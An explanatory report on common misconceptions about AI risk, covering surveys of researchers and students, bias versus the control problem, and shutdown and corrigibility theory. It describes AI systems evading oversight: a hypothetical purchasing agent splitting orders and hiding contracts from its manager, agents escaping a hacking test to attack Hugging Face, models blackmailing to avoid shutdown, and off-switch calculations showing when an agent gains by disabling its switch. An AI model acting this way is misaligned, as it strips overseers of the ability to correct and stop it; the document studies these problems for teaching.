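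Field also asked respondents to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, another the belief that catastrophe is impossible, and a third the belief that badly behaved AIs can be turned off. Only the third belief, as stated, can fail the strict test. The other two respondents seem to have used "misconception" to mean a forecast they reject.

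Field sees two worldviews in the answers, one of AI as a controllable tool and one of AI as an uncontrollable agent. The beliefs tend to go together, but less neatly than these labels suggest. He linked two beliefs whenever their correlation reached 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

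### Three or four people

Of the survey respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the rest. This is the most striking contrast in the survey, but the 15% is only three or four people. Only 23% of the sample knew the term that well, which is about 26 people if all 111 answered, or 20 if only about 87 did, as in the last part of the survey.

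Four of the 26 researchers agreed (15%), so the true share among such researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 35%. The gap is probably not pure chance, but Field compared several terms with several beliefs, which made finding a large gap more likely.

It also doesn't show that knowledge changed anyone's mind. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably seven of them. Their average for the off-switch statement was 1.29 out of 5, which is too low for any of them to have agreed with it. Most had come through the safety fellowship, which people presumably apply for because they are already worried. If all seven knew "scalable oversight", then four of the other 19 people who knew the term agreed with the statement, or 21%. That is still well below 41%, but self-selection may also explain much of the remaining gap, since people who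 distrust off switches have more reason to read about oversight.

Respondents also rated their familiarity with each term, and self-ratings can be a poor guide to knowledge. *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students* (Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues, 2025) found that German students did better on a knowledge test than British and American students but were less confident in their grasp of AI. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that students who rated their AI literacy higher tended to score lower on a short test, although the correlation of −0.39 was not statistically significant.

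Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of "instrumental convergence". In his results, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and the share is higher if any of the 63% recognised the name. People can also accept the idea without knowing the term, and half the sample expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation.

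### Four short readings

Field assigned readings at random, which could have shown whether information changes beliefs. One was an excerpt from Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, summarising the fears about misaligned AI. Another was Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about technologies other than AI. The third was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness". The comparison group read a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI.

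After reading, people were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to think researchers should be concerned. Field found the changes too small to establish an effect, and the four groups responded similarly. Readers rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

He takes the small changes as evidence that experts have robust worldviews that resist new arguments. He may be right, but the experiment was a weak test. Each text took less than five minutes to read, and the 87 people were divided among four texts, with about 22 reading each. A modest effect would be easy to miss in groups that small, and a lecture course might change views more than a single excerpt does.

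### What students said after lectures on AI risk

The account of students comes from an instructor who posts as dvd on the online forum LessWrong. He teaches courses on global politics at an urban public university in a Democratic-leaning American state, with fairly competitive admissions and a good local reputation. Most of his students are not technical. They had read and heard lectures about AI, its geopolitics and its risks, and had nearly finished a project with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

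Every student wrote down their views before class, and speaking in the discussion was voluntary. dvd combined the written views and discussions from spring and summer 2026 with what he heard at a day-long AI workshop for a student organisation. He describes the result as a synthetic consensus and mostly gives rough impressions of how many people held each view. He thinks his own opinions probably influenced the students.

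Another instructor, who had taught undergraduates about AI at a state school that year, compared dvd's nine points with their own experience.

| Belief among dvd's students | The other instructor's students | Kind of belief |
|---|---|---|
| AI has not made rapid progress | Not noticed either way | Misconception |
| AI will wreck their careers, the economy and the social contract | Mostly negative too | Contested |
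| Society should pause the deployment of AI rather than its training | Did not really come up | Contested |
| Warnings of existential risk distract from urgent problems | Few remembered saying so | Contested |
| It is good if AI leaders fear extinction, because they might stop | Not remembered | Contested |
| AI will not go rogue, because it has no desires | Fairly common | Misconception in part |
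| The Hugging Face incident was not misalignment | Had not happened yet | Misconception |
| AI is a bubble about to burst | Common | Contested |
| Children rely too much on AI | Roughly similar | Contested |

The students saw AI as a mature technology that still improves, the way phones do. Most had started using chatbots soon after ChatGPT appeared, and GPT-4 could already do nearly everything they wanted for school. When dvd let them try GPT-2, a much older model, they conceded that there had been progress since then. But his history lesson backfired, because students who learned that computers had beaten people at chess before the students were born wondered why so little had happened since. They may be right that a chatbot's help with homework has changed little for them, but they are mistaken to judge the whole technology by it.

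The students clearly agreed that ChatGPT cannot want to avoid being shut down and will stop when told, because it does nothing until someone types a prompt. Their project may have reinforced this belief, since Claude Code built what they asked for. Whether an AI could have desires is contested, but the students also rejected the weaker claim that an AI might act as if it had goals. That conflicts with laboratory results, such as models disabling simulated oversight. The students also expected a very capable paperclip-making AI to do what its owner meant because it would understand what that was, but a system can understand a request without acting on it.

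Some of the students' contested conclusions rested on bad arguments. Many doubted that AI leaders sincerely fear extinction, reasoning that nobody would build a machine they expected to kill everyone. But a person might build it out of fear that a less careful rival would do so first. The students made a better argument about responsibility, comparing talk of "rogue AI" to a carmaker blaming "rogue cars" for faulty brakes. dvd regards this as a moral point about who should answer for the harm, and it doesn't depend on whether the AI has goals.

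Only the summer students discussed the Hugging Face incident, in which a model taking a hacking test at OpenAI escaped the closed system meant to contain it and attacked another company. They were unimpressed because, as they saw it, OpenAI had told a model to hack and it had hacked. That reasoning is wrong if alignment means doing what designers intend, since nobody intended the model to leave the test. People disagree about how much the incident matters. dvd admits that he spent little time on it and may not have explained it well, so the students may have lacked the facts. The students were more interested in tests in which a model used blackmail to avoid shutdown.

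Their predictions about the economy were bleak and sometimes inconsistent. Many raised their hands when asked whether they would personally starve because of AI, yet nearly all expected the AI bubble to burst soon. Some mistakenly took the withdrawal of certain image models as proof that progress was going backwards, but a company can drop a product for reasons unrelated to what the technology can do.

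A reader who graduated in June 2026 recognised three of the nine beliefs as common among classmates: the bleak outlook, the belief that existential risk is a distraction, and the belief that AI is a bubble. The graduate had not come across the others, but had mostly talked to computer science students who were concerned about AI risk. The beliefs that AI has no desires and that existential risk is a distraction were therefore each common in two of the three accounts. None of the three people counted how many classmates held each belief, and people who comment on a forum devoted largely to AI risk are not typical observers.

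dvd's students held these beliefs after the readings and lectures, so a few classes on AI risk are evidently not enough to remove them. But he describes no earlier measurement, and it's possible that even more students held them before the course.

### Misconceptions about AI in general

*Myths, mis- and preconceptions of artificial intelligence* (Bewersdorff, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies of what learners believe about AI. Eight covered university students, and six of those were about medical students. The review grouped 110 reported ideas into eight themes. Five studies found learners treating AI systems as humanlike, and six found negative views of AI's effects on people and society. Those numbers count studies, so they don't show how many learners held each idea.

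None of the categories in the review by Bewersdorff and colleagues covers alignment or shutdown. The closest item is a worry, reported in one study, about being unable to follow and control the advance of AI. Under autonomy, they list the belief that AI can work without human input and the opposite belief that it cannot learn or function without humans. Both are misconceptions if applied to all AI at every stage, because an agent can carry out a long task alone, but people still had to build and train it.

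The beliefs in the review are also not all errors, as its authors acknowledge. One, that AI algorithms make mistakes, is true, and another, that AI threatens society, is contested.

Many people also misunderstand how AI works. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) discusses an August 2025 Searchlight Institute survey of 2,301 American adults, in which 45% thought a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. These misconceptions make the control problem hard to understand, because a script has no learned behaviour that could differ from what its writers intended.

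Students don't necessarily understand AI better. *Perceptions, Attitudes, and Use of AI by Medical Students* reports that 57.4% of 1,342 students gave an incorrect definition of AI and only 5.0% gave a correct one, with little difference between academic years. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) found notable misconceptions in 63 university students' explanations of why chatbots make things up.

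People also make opposite mistakes about what drives a system's behaviour. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* found that almost half of the participants in a German survey believed language models had learned to understand language as a human does. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. Experienced users saw an error, whereas novices thought the model was acting of its own accord and became uneasy. In *Grounding Insight* (2026), Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens examined 816 statements by people who had watched learning agents. Observers often thought an agent was behaving randomly or had no goal when it was trying out actions to learn. A student could therefore mistake a malfunction for intention and also miss the objective of an agent that looks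 clumsy.

Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that researchers, too, can hold informal theories of AI alongside technical ones. Each of his six misconceptions is a true idea extended too far. The one about alignment is that safety training adds a removable filter to a neutral model. Some products do have separate filters, but training changes the same internal numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills. He pairs the belief that language models think like humans with the belief that they understand nothing at all, and considers both wrong. Lin gives examples of five of the misconceptions from publishers' policies on AI, but found none of the alignment misconception. He doesn't estimate how many people hold any of the six.

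Opinion surveys of students are easier to find, but they mostly measure contested views. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), about 40% of the 273 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The 98 students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree than the 175 who had not, but students already concerned about AI may have been more likely to take such a class.

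A test of what students know about alignment is much harder to find. Hornberger and colleagues gave 30 questions about AI to 1,465 students in Germany, Britain and the United States in December 2023. The average score was 15, compared with about 7.5 from guessing. The topics included machine learning, data, ethics, legal challenges and the risks of AI, but none of the question labels mentions alignment, control or shutdown. The topic closest to control was the human role in AI, which had two questions. On one of them, 27% of students chose the right answer, about the same as guessing. An older set of 20 questions, described in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), covers general concepts, logic systems and machine learning.

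## Confusing bias with the control problem

None of the tests described so far measures whether students can tell bias from the control problem, so nobody knows how many confuse the two. The mistake would be easy to make, because most AI ethics courses cover bias and few cover control in much depth. A student who has spent several weeks on unfair algorithms might assume that an AI system is under control once it treats everyone fairly.

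### A biased system and an uncontrolled one

Bias is a question of how a system's errors and burdens fall across groups of people, while control is a question of whether people can direct the system and correct it when it goes wrong. Two invented cases show how much the answers can differ.

A bank uses a classifier, a program that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "reject". A thousand people apply from each of two ethnic groups, and 800 in each group would repay. The classifier is biased: it wrongly rejects 40 of those 800 in the first group (5%) and 160 in the second (20%). The bank knows this and still has complete control over the classifier, because it can change the cut-off, retrain the classifier or go back to human loan officers whenever it likes, and the classifier does nothing to prevent it.

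A hospital uses an AI agent to buy supplies as cheaply as possible. The manager requires her signature on any order above $10,000, so the agent splits a $48,000 order for gloves into five orders of $9,600. When she forbids splitting orders, the agent signs a year-long contract with small monthly payments and files it under a heading she never checks. The agent evades her corrections, but it judges every supplier by the same formula, so an auditor who compared its treatment of small and large suppliers, or local and foreign ones, would find no bias.

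So neither problem implies the other, though a system can have both. Even if the bank controls its classifier, it still has to choose a standard of fairness. Suppose that 80% of the first group would repay a loan but only 60% of the second. A classifier that never made a mistake would approve the two groups at those same rates. Some people would call that fair because the error rates are equal. Others would object to the unequal approval rates, especially if past discrimination explains why fewer people in the second group can repay.

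Real cases are less clear-cut, because an owner can correct only the bias it knows about. Noticing faults is part of control, so a bank that never compared its classifier's error rates would have less control over it than the bank thought. Even then, unlike the purchasing agent, the classifier would not be hiding anything.

It also matters who has control, because the bank can correct the classifier but a rejected applicant can't. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety, and lists people's lack of recourse against automated decisions among the concerns that appear almost only in the ethics papers. A student who learns about control only from safety research could easily assume that nobody has grounds for complaint if the owner is in charge.

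### Bias as misalignment that already exists

The best argument for teaching the two problems together is that they can have the same cause. The bank's developers might have told the classifier to minimise losses from unpaid loans. That objective gives no weight to treating reliable borrowers alike. The hospital's objective included dollars but not the manager's wish for a say in large purchases. Stuart Russell's summary of the worry about advanced AI, that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", fits both cases.

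Some teachers answer students who think AI ethics matters more than alignment by presenting bias as misalignment that is already happening. The Princeton lecturer who cited Facebook's recommendations in 2022 made a similar argument about present harms. This approach makes an abstract problem concrete and shows that an objective can go wrong without superintelligence, malice or a robot. It also means that students who care about discrimination don't have to choose between ethics and alignment.

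Whether bias is misalignment depends partly on the definition. Field defined alignment for his respondents as getting AI systems to reliably pursue "human values and interests". By that definition, a discriminatory classifier is misaligned whatever the bank wanted. By the narrower definition, which is based on what designers or users intend, a classifier the bank built to exclude an ethnic group is aligned, like the agent that falsifies orders for a crooked manager. A classifier trained on too little data about a group may be incompetent rather than misaligned.

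Describing bias as misalignment also obscures a distinctive feature of the control problem, which is that a system may resist correction. The loan classifier has no incentive to resist, so a student who takes it as the standard example may conclude that every misaligned system can be repaired once somebody finds the fault. That approach would fail with the purchasing agent, which looks for a way around each new rule.

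Confusing the two also obscures some of what matters about bias. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame the institutions and history that a system reproduces. If banks refused a group credit for decades, its members may have short credit records, and improving the classifier's objective will not lengthen them. A student who thinks of bias as a technical error may never ask whether the bank should rely on credit records at all.

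Roytburg and Miller see the two approaches as complementary and write that "a truly safe system must be just". It is reasonable to want AI to be just, but a safe system isn't just by definition, and measures that serve one aim can damage the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite work in which methods for reducing toxic language in language models biased the models' predictions against marginalised groups.

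Researchers seem willing to accept a broad definition of safety. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 1,329 researchers in 2023 how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half of them saw a definition with an extra example about bias, which made no difference to the answers. Overall, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Respondents may already have thought of bias as part of safety, or one more example may have been too small a change to matter.

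### The claim that warnings distract

Many people who can tell the problems apart still think that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today. dvd's students said this, and so, in effect, did one of Field's respondents. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, this person replied that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". *Big bang, low bar* criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

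Members of the public make a related argument. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why some Americans reject a statement by the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other things mattered more, and younger people said so more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%). But the other priorities they had in mind were mostly nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, so the figures are weak evidence of how many people would put AI bias first.

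Existential risk and control are also different subjects. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main routes to extinction. The first is accidents with AI or misuse of it, for example to make biological weapons. The second is AI systems that pursue goals against human interests. Only the second is clearly a failure of control. Many failures of control also fall far short of existential risk. If an AI system fills a hospital's cupboard with unwanted gloves, the harm is already present, and a teacher can discuss it without mentioning extinction.

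Swoboda and colleagues turned the distraction claim into a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether existential-risk talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

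Swoboda and colleagues found the argument largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, for example, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. However, a few selected examples can't establish what happened to attention or money overall. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that there may be some trade-offs. Cleaning biased training data, for instance, could be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but nearly useless to someone worried about extinction. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so they are not all neutral observers.

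### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Except for a control group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. These were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, also how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

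The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms such as bias did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm.

One result did suggest that the headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, those headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not find this drop. Across all its groups, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Their answers about the two kinds of harm also formed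 separate clusters, so they seem to have treated the two as distinct.

These are good experiments, but they test only part of the distraction claim. Participants gave their ratings soon after reading a handful of headlines, whereas students hear about AI for years. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, without having to choose between them as a minister with time for only one bill must. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the findings weigh against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

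### The 3% in the University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that researchers at University College London ran in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They read 3,718 answers and gave each up to three codes.

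| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the figure for existential risk a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term dangers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, goes further and answers her title's question with "Our survey suggests not". She reports the details fairly, including the separate group who worried about alignment and control, but her answer doesn't follow from the data. Respondents were asked for one main worry, so a researcher who named misinformation may also be concerned about extinction.

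By the same reasoning, the 4.5% figure for bias would show that AI researchers aren't concerned about it. Anyone who uses the survey to argue that courses should teach bias instead of control has to explain why a gap of half a percentage point matters. The codes for existential risk and for alignment and control together account for up to 7.4% of answers, depending on how many answers received both.

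The results also depend on who answered. About 8% of women named bias, compared with 4% of men. Among researchers who think AGI is inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't. The response rate was 7.6%, and O'Donovan and colleagues warn that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

Grace and colleagues got very different results because they asked different questions. Their respondents rated 11 possible scenarios separately, including AI that worsens injustice through bias and a powerful AI whose wrongly set goals cause a catastrophe. For each scenario, over 30% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The median respondent also gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome of advanced AI, such as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for such probabilities treats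 researchers as forecasters and leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk. The criticism is fair, but the two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about deepfakes.

### A dispute about priorities

Grace and colleagues also asked about Russell's worry that advanced AI will deliver what people ask for and not what they want. Over half the respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. A teacher would be wrong to mark this combination of views as a misunderstanding.

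Whether present harms should come first is contested, because the answer depends on forecasts, on what work on each problem could achieve, and on how much weight to give people who are suffering now. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defends putting present harms first, partly by objecting that believers in AGI take its arrival for granted when they should treat it as one possible result of policy. A student can agree with that ranking and still understand the control problem well.

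It is a mistake for a student to argue that existential risk isn't real because it distracts from bias, since a risk can distract from other problems and still be real. It would also be a mistake to say that research has shown that warnings about existential risk reduce people's concern about present harms, since the experiments did not find this.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) puts present harms first without making these errors. It argues that most time and money should go to more urgent problems, but accepts that misalignment is real and that work on today's cases may help with later ones. Part of its reasoning is out of date. In July 2025 it reported no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at a technician's level, but agents now do a growing share of the research at leading companies. Readers who share its priorities need a better reason to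 think there is plenty of time.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* goes further, arguing that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely and that work on tangible problems can reduce this risk without making the risk itself a global priority. This is plausible for some kinds of work, such as rules that require companies to report incidents, which would help with both the loan classifier and the purchasing agent. But equalising the classifier's error rates would do nothing about an agent that hides contracts from its manager.

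### Attempts to join the two fields

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have also studied how the ethics and safety fields might work together. They had the language model GPT-6 Luna score each paper in their study for how far it engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They labelled 95.4% of the papers "disengaged". Of the other 163, 72 presented both fields' concerns without really connecting them, 59 did connect them, and 32 were confrontational. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, though only 1.48% of ethics papers were.

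"Disengaged" is a harsh word for many of these papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but the label also covers papers that had no reason to mention it. The scores are also somewhat uncertain, because agreement between the researchers and the model was modest at first and became substantial only after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

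Roytburg and Miller's evidence that the fields are separate is also mixed. They found that 5% of papers supplied over 85% of the connections between the fields, so those connections could weaken seriously if a few people changed jobs. But by their keyword count, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Some may only have borrowed a word such as "robustness", but others probably know more about the other field than one would guess from their collaborators.

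The two fields overlap most directly on values. About 31% of the bridging papers covered moral reasoning and 25% covered reward learning, compared with roughly 10% for each among the disengaged papers. A typical bridging paper takes a method from safety research, such as training a model on people's preferences, and discusses whose preferences to use. Confrontational papers often express doubt that conflicting values can be combined into a single target. None of the 59 bridging papers covered resistance to adversarial attacks, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers.

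Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the fields to work on common problems without having to agree on a philosophy. Their suggestions include jointly working out what a test of an AI system can establish, and studying how safeguards from one field affect those from the other. They found only six papers that connected the fields on the risks of many AI systems interacting. One such risk is that several landlords' pricing agents learn to keep rents high together. Each landlord might be able to correct his own agent, but nobody would be in charge of the market. The tenants with the fewest alternatives would probably pay the most.

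## Treating shutdown as a complete solution

If one of those landlords decided that his pricing agent had gone too far, he would probably switch it off. Many people treat shutdown as a solution to the whole control problem, and about a third of the AI researchers and engineers in Field's survey agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. That is true only if people notice the fault in time and someone has the authority to stop the system and is willing to use it. Shutdown must also stop every copy and do less harm than letting the system continue, and the system must not interfere.

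Each condition may be quite likely to hold for an ordinary office program. But if each held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 77%. The conditions are probably not independent, since a company that doesn't watch its agents is also unlikely to have decided who may stop them.

### Five conditions for a successful stop

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how hard it can be to notice a fault in time. Early reports described a single model that had escaped its test. Later investigations found that some 1,200 OpenAI agents had set up their own message board and 700 of them had joined the attack, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt dangerous machines. Hugging Face blocked the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI, the company able to shut the agents down, traced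 the attack to them only four days later. Agents can also go wrong through a series of small steps, none of them alarming. Engineers can monitor for this. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened.

Someone who notices a fault still has to act. Before dawn one day in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button beside him. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

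It may not even be clear who is allowed to stop an AI agent. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but Perez points out that it doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. He surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. In the earlier sales office example, a junior colleague who spots phantom orders on a Friday evening may well leave the matter until Monday.

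The switch also has to reach everything that is running. Suppose the sales agent has written a program that sends discount offers every night from a colleague's account. If the company closes the agent's account, the agent stops, but the program keeps sending offers. The problem is worse for a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, because it cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

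Shutting down a system can itself cause damage. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the leak the operators wanted to prevent, so they have to shut the plant down in a fixed order. Shutting down an AI system that runs the plant would need the same care. A shutdown can also disrupt the work of people who use the system. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including people using one of them to defend computer networks. Full service returned on 1 July. The episode shows that a company can withdraw a leading model quickly, but people may be much more reluctant to withdraw one that hospitals and banks depend on.

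Interference by the machine itself is what distinguishes AI from escalators and chemical plants. A train may be slow to stop because of its momentum, but it doesn't plan around its brakes. Many AI systems don't either. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system that does not know people could shut it down and has no means of preventing them. Whether MuZero shuts down therefore depends only on what people want. With an agent that can disable its switch or copy itself to another server, it also depends on what the agent wants. (Thornley uses "know" and "want" as shorthand for how a system acts.)

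Perez also tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that are doing harm. He had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database, and in about 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, what was missing was mostly clear legal authority for deepfakes, fraud and similar harms, and mostly the technical means for vehicles, robots and agents. The 80% probably exaggerates the problem, because a database of harms leaves out most cases in which someone stopped the system in time, and some incidents, such as a single fake image, leave nothing running to stop.

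### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game between a person and a robot to work out when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. Suppose the robot is a version of the hospital's purchasing agent that aims at whatever is best for the manager but is unsure what that is. It is considering a large contract for gloves. Let U be the contract's value to her, positive if it would benefit her and negative if it would harm her.

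The agent has three options. It can bypass her and sign the contract at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can show her the contract and wait, which leaves her free to switch it off. If she knows what the contract is worth and chooses sensibly, she lets the agent sign when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting then yields the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0).

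Because the agent doesn't know U, it has to compare averages, weighted by how likely it thinks each value is. Signing is worth E[U], the expected value of U, and switching off is worth 0, so the better of these two options is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from waiting is therefore:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as the larger of E[U] and 0. The gain is positive whenever the agent thinks the contract could be either good or harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information cannot leave a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here the information is the manager's choice, which tells the agent whether the contract is good for her.

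Suppose the agent thinks the contract is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Signing at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because the manager blocks the contract if it is harmful. The agent therefore gains 4 by letting her keep the off switch.

That assumes she never makes a mistake. If she chooses wrongly at rate e, she will block some good contracts and approve some harmful ones. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e, which falls below 2 once e exceeds 0.4. An agent that expects her to be wrong more than 40% of the time will therefore estimate that it serves her better by acting without her approval.

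The agent's confidence matters just as much, as the same calculation shows for three levels of it.

| Agent's probability that the contract is good | Value of signing | Value of waiting | Signing wins once e exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0 |

With these stakes, the agent waits only if the manager is wrong less often than the agent expects to be wrong itself. An agent that is certain the contract is good gains nothing by waiting if the manager is perfect, and if she errs even rarely, it does better by disabling the switch. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who expects AI systems to become better informed than their supervisors.

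Higher stakes give the agent more reason to wait. If a harmful contract would cost 100 instead of 10, an agent that is 95% sure the contract is good should still wait unless the manager is wrong more than about 34% of the time.

A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and they think it would be irresponsible for the car to give the child an off switch. They also concede that designers cannot simply make a machine as uncertain as possible, because an agent with too little confidence in its own estimates is easy to correct but not very useful. An agent with another way to learn what its human supervisor wants might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself what to do.

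Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) spells out that in the original game, the person knows exactly what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent may then avoid shutdown even when the person is rational and both want the same outcome. For example, the purchasing agent might know that the usual supplier is about to close and expect the manager, who doesn't know this, to refuse a contract she needs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is fallible, a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

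Students can easily miss that the machine in the game has to be uncertain about its goal, not just about whether it will succeed. The agent with a target of $500,000 in sales may be very unsure whether customers will buy, but it is certain that its goal is sales. When the company tries to switch it off, the agent learns nothing that would change that goal and could only lose its chance of reaching the target. The game describes one way to build a machine that accepts correction, and most developers have not built their systems that way.

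### Why corrigibility is hard to specify

Corrigibility involves more than allowing shutdown. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a system that would tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off and would not deceive its programmers. It would also repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it, and make sure that any new agents it built were corrigible too. They focused on shutdown as a small test case. Shutdown is a good place to start because, as *Human Control* (2023) points out, a system that is off is unlikely to resist further correction.

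The obvious method is to give the agent one reward for doing its job and another for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the agent expects a reward of 10 from the job and 3 from shutting down, it has a reason to prevent the press. If it expects 20 from shutting down, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. The two rewards have to match, and keep matching as the agent's prospects change. An agent that wins the lottery, for instance, would lose much more by shutting down, so its shutdown reward would have to rise too.

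Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, had proposed a way to keep them matched, called utility indifference. When someone presses the button, the agent gets compensation equal to what it would have expected if nobody had pressed it. This removes any reason for the agent to use resources to prevent the press, but also any reason to use them to keep the button useful. If such an agent wrote software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command.

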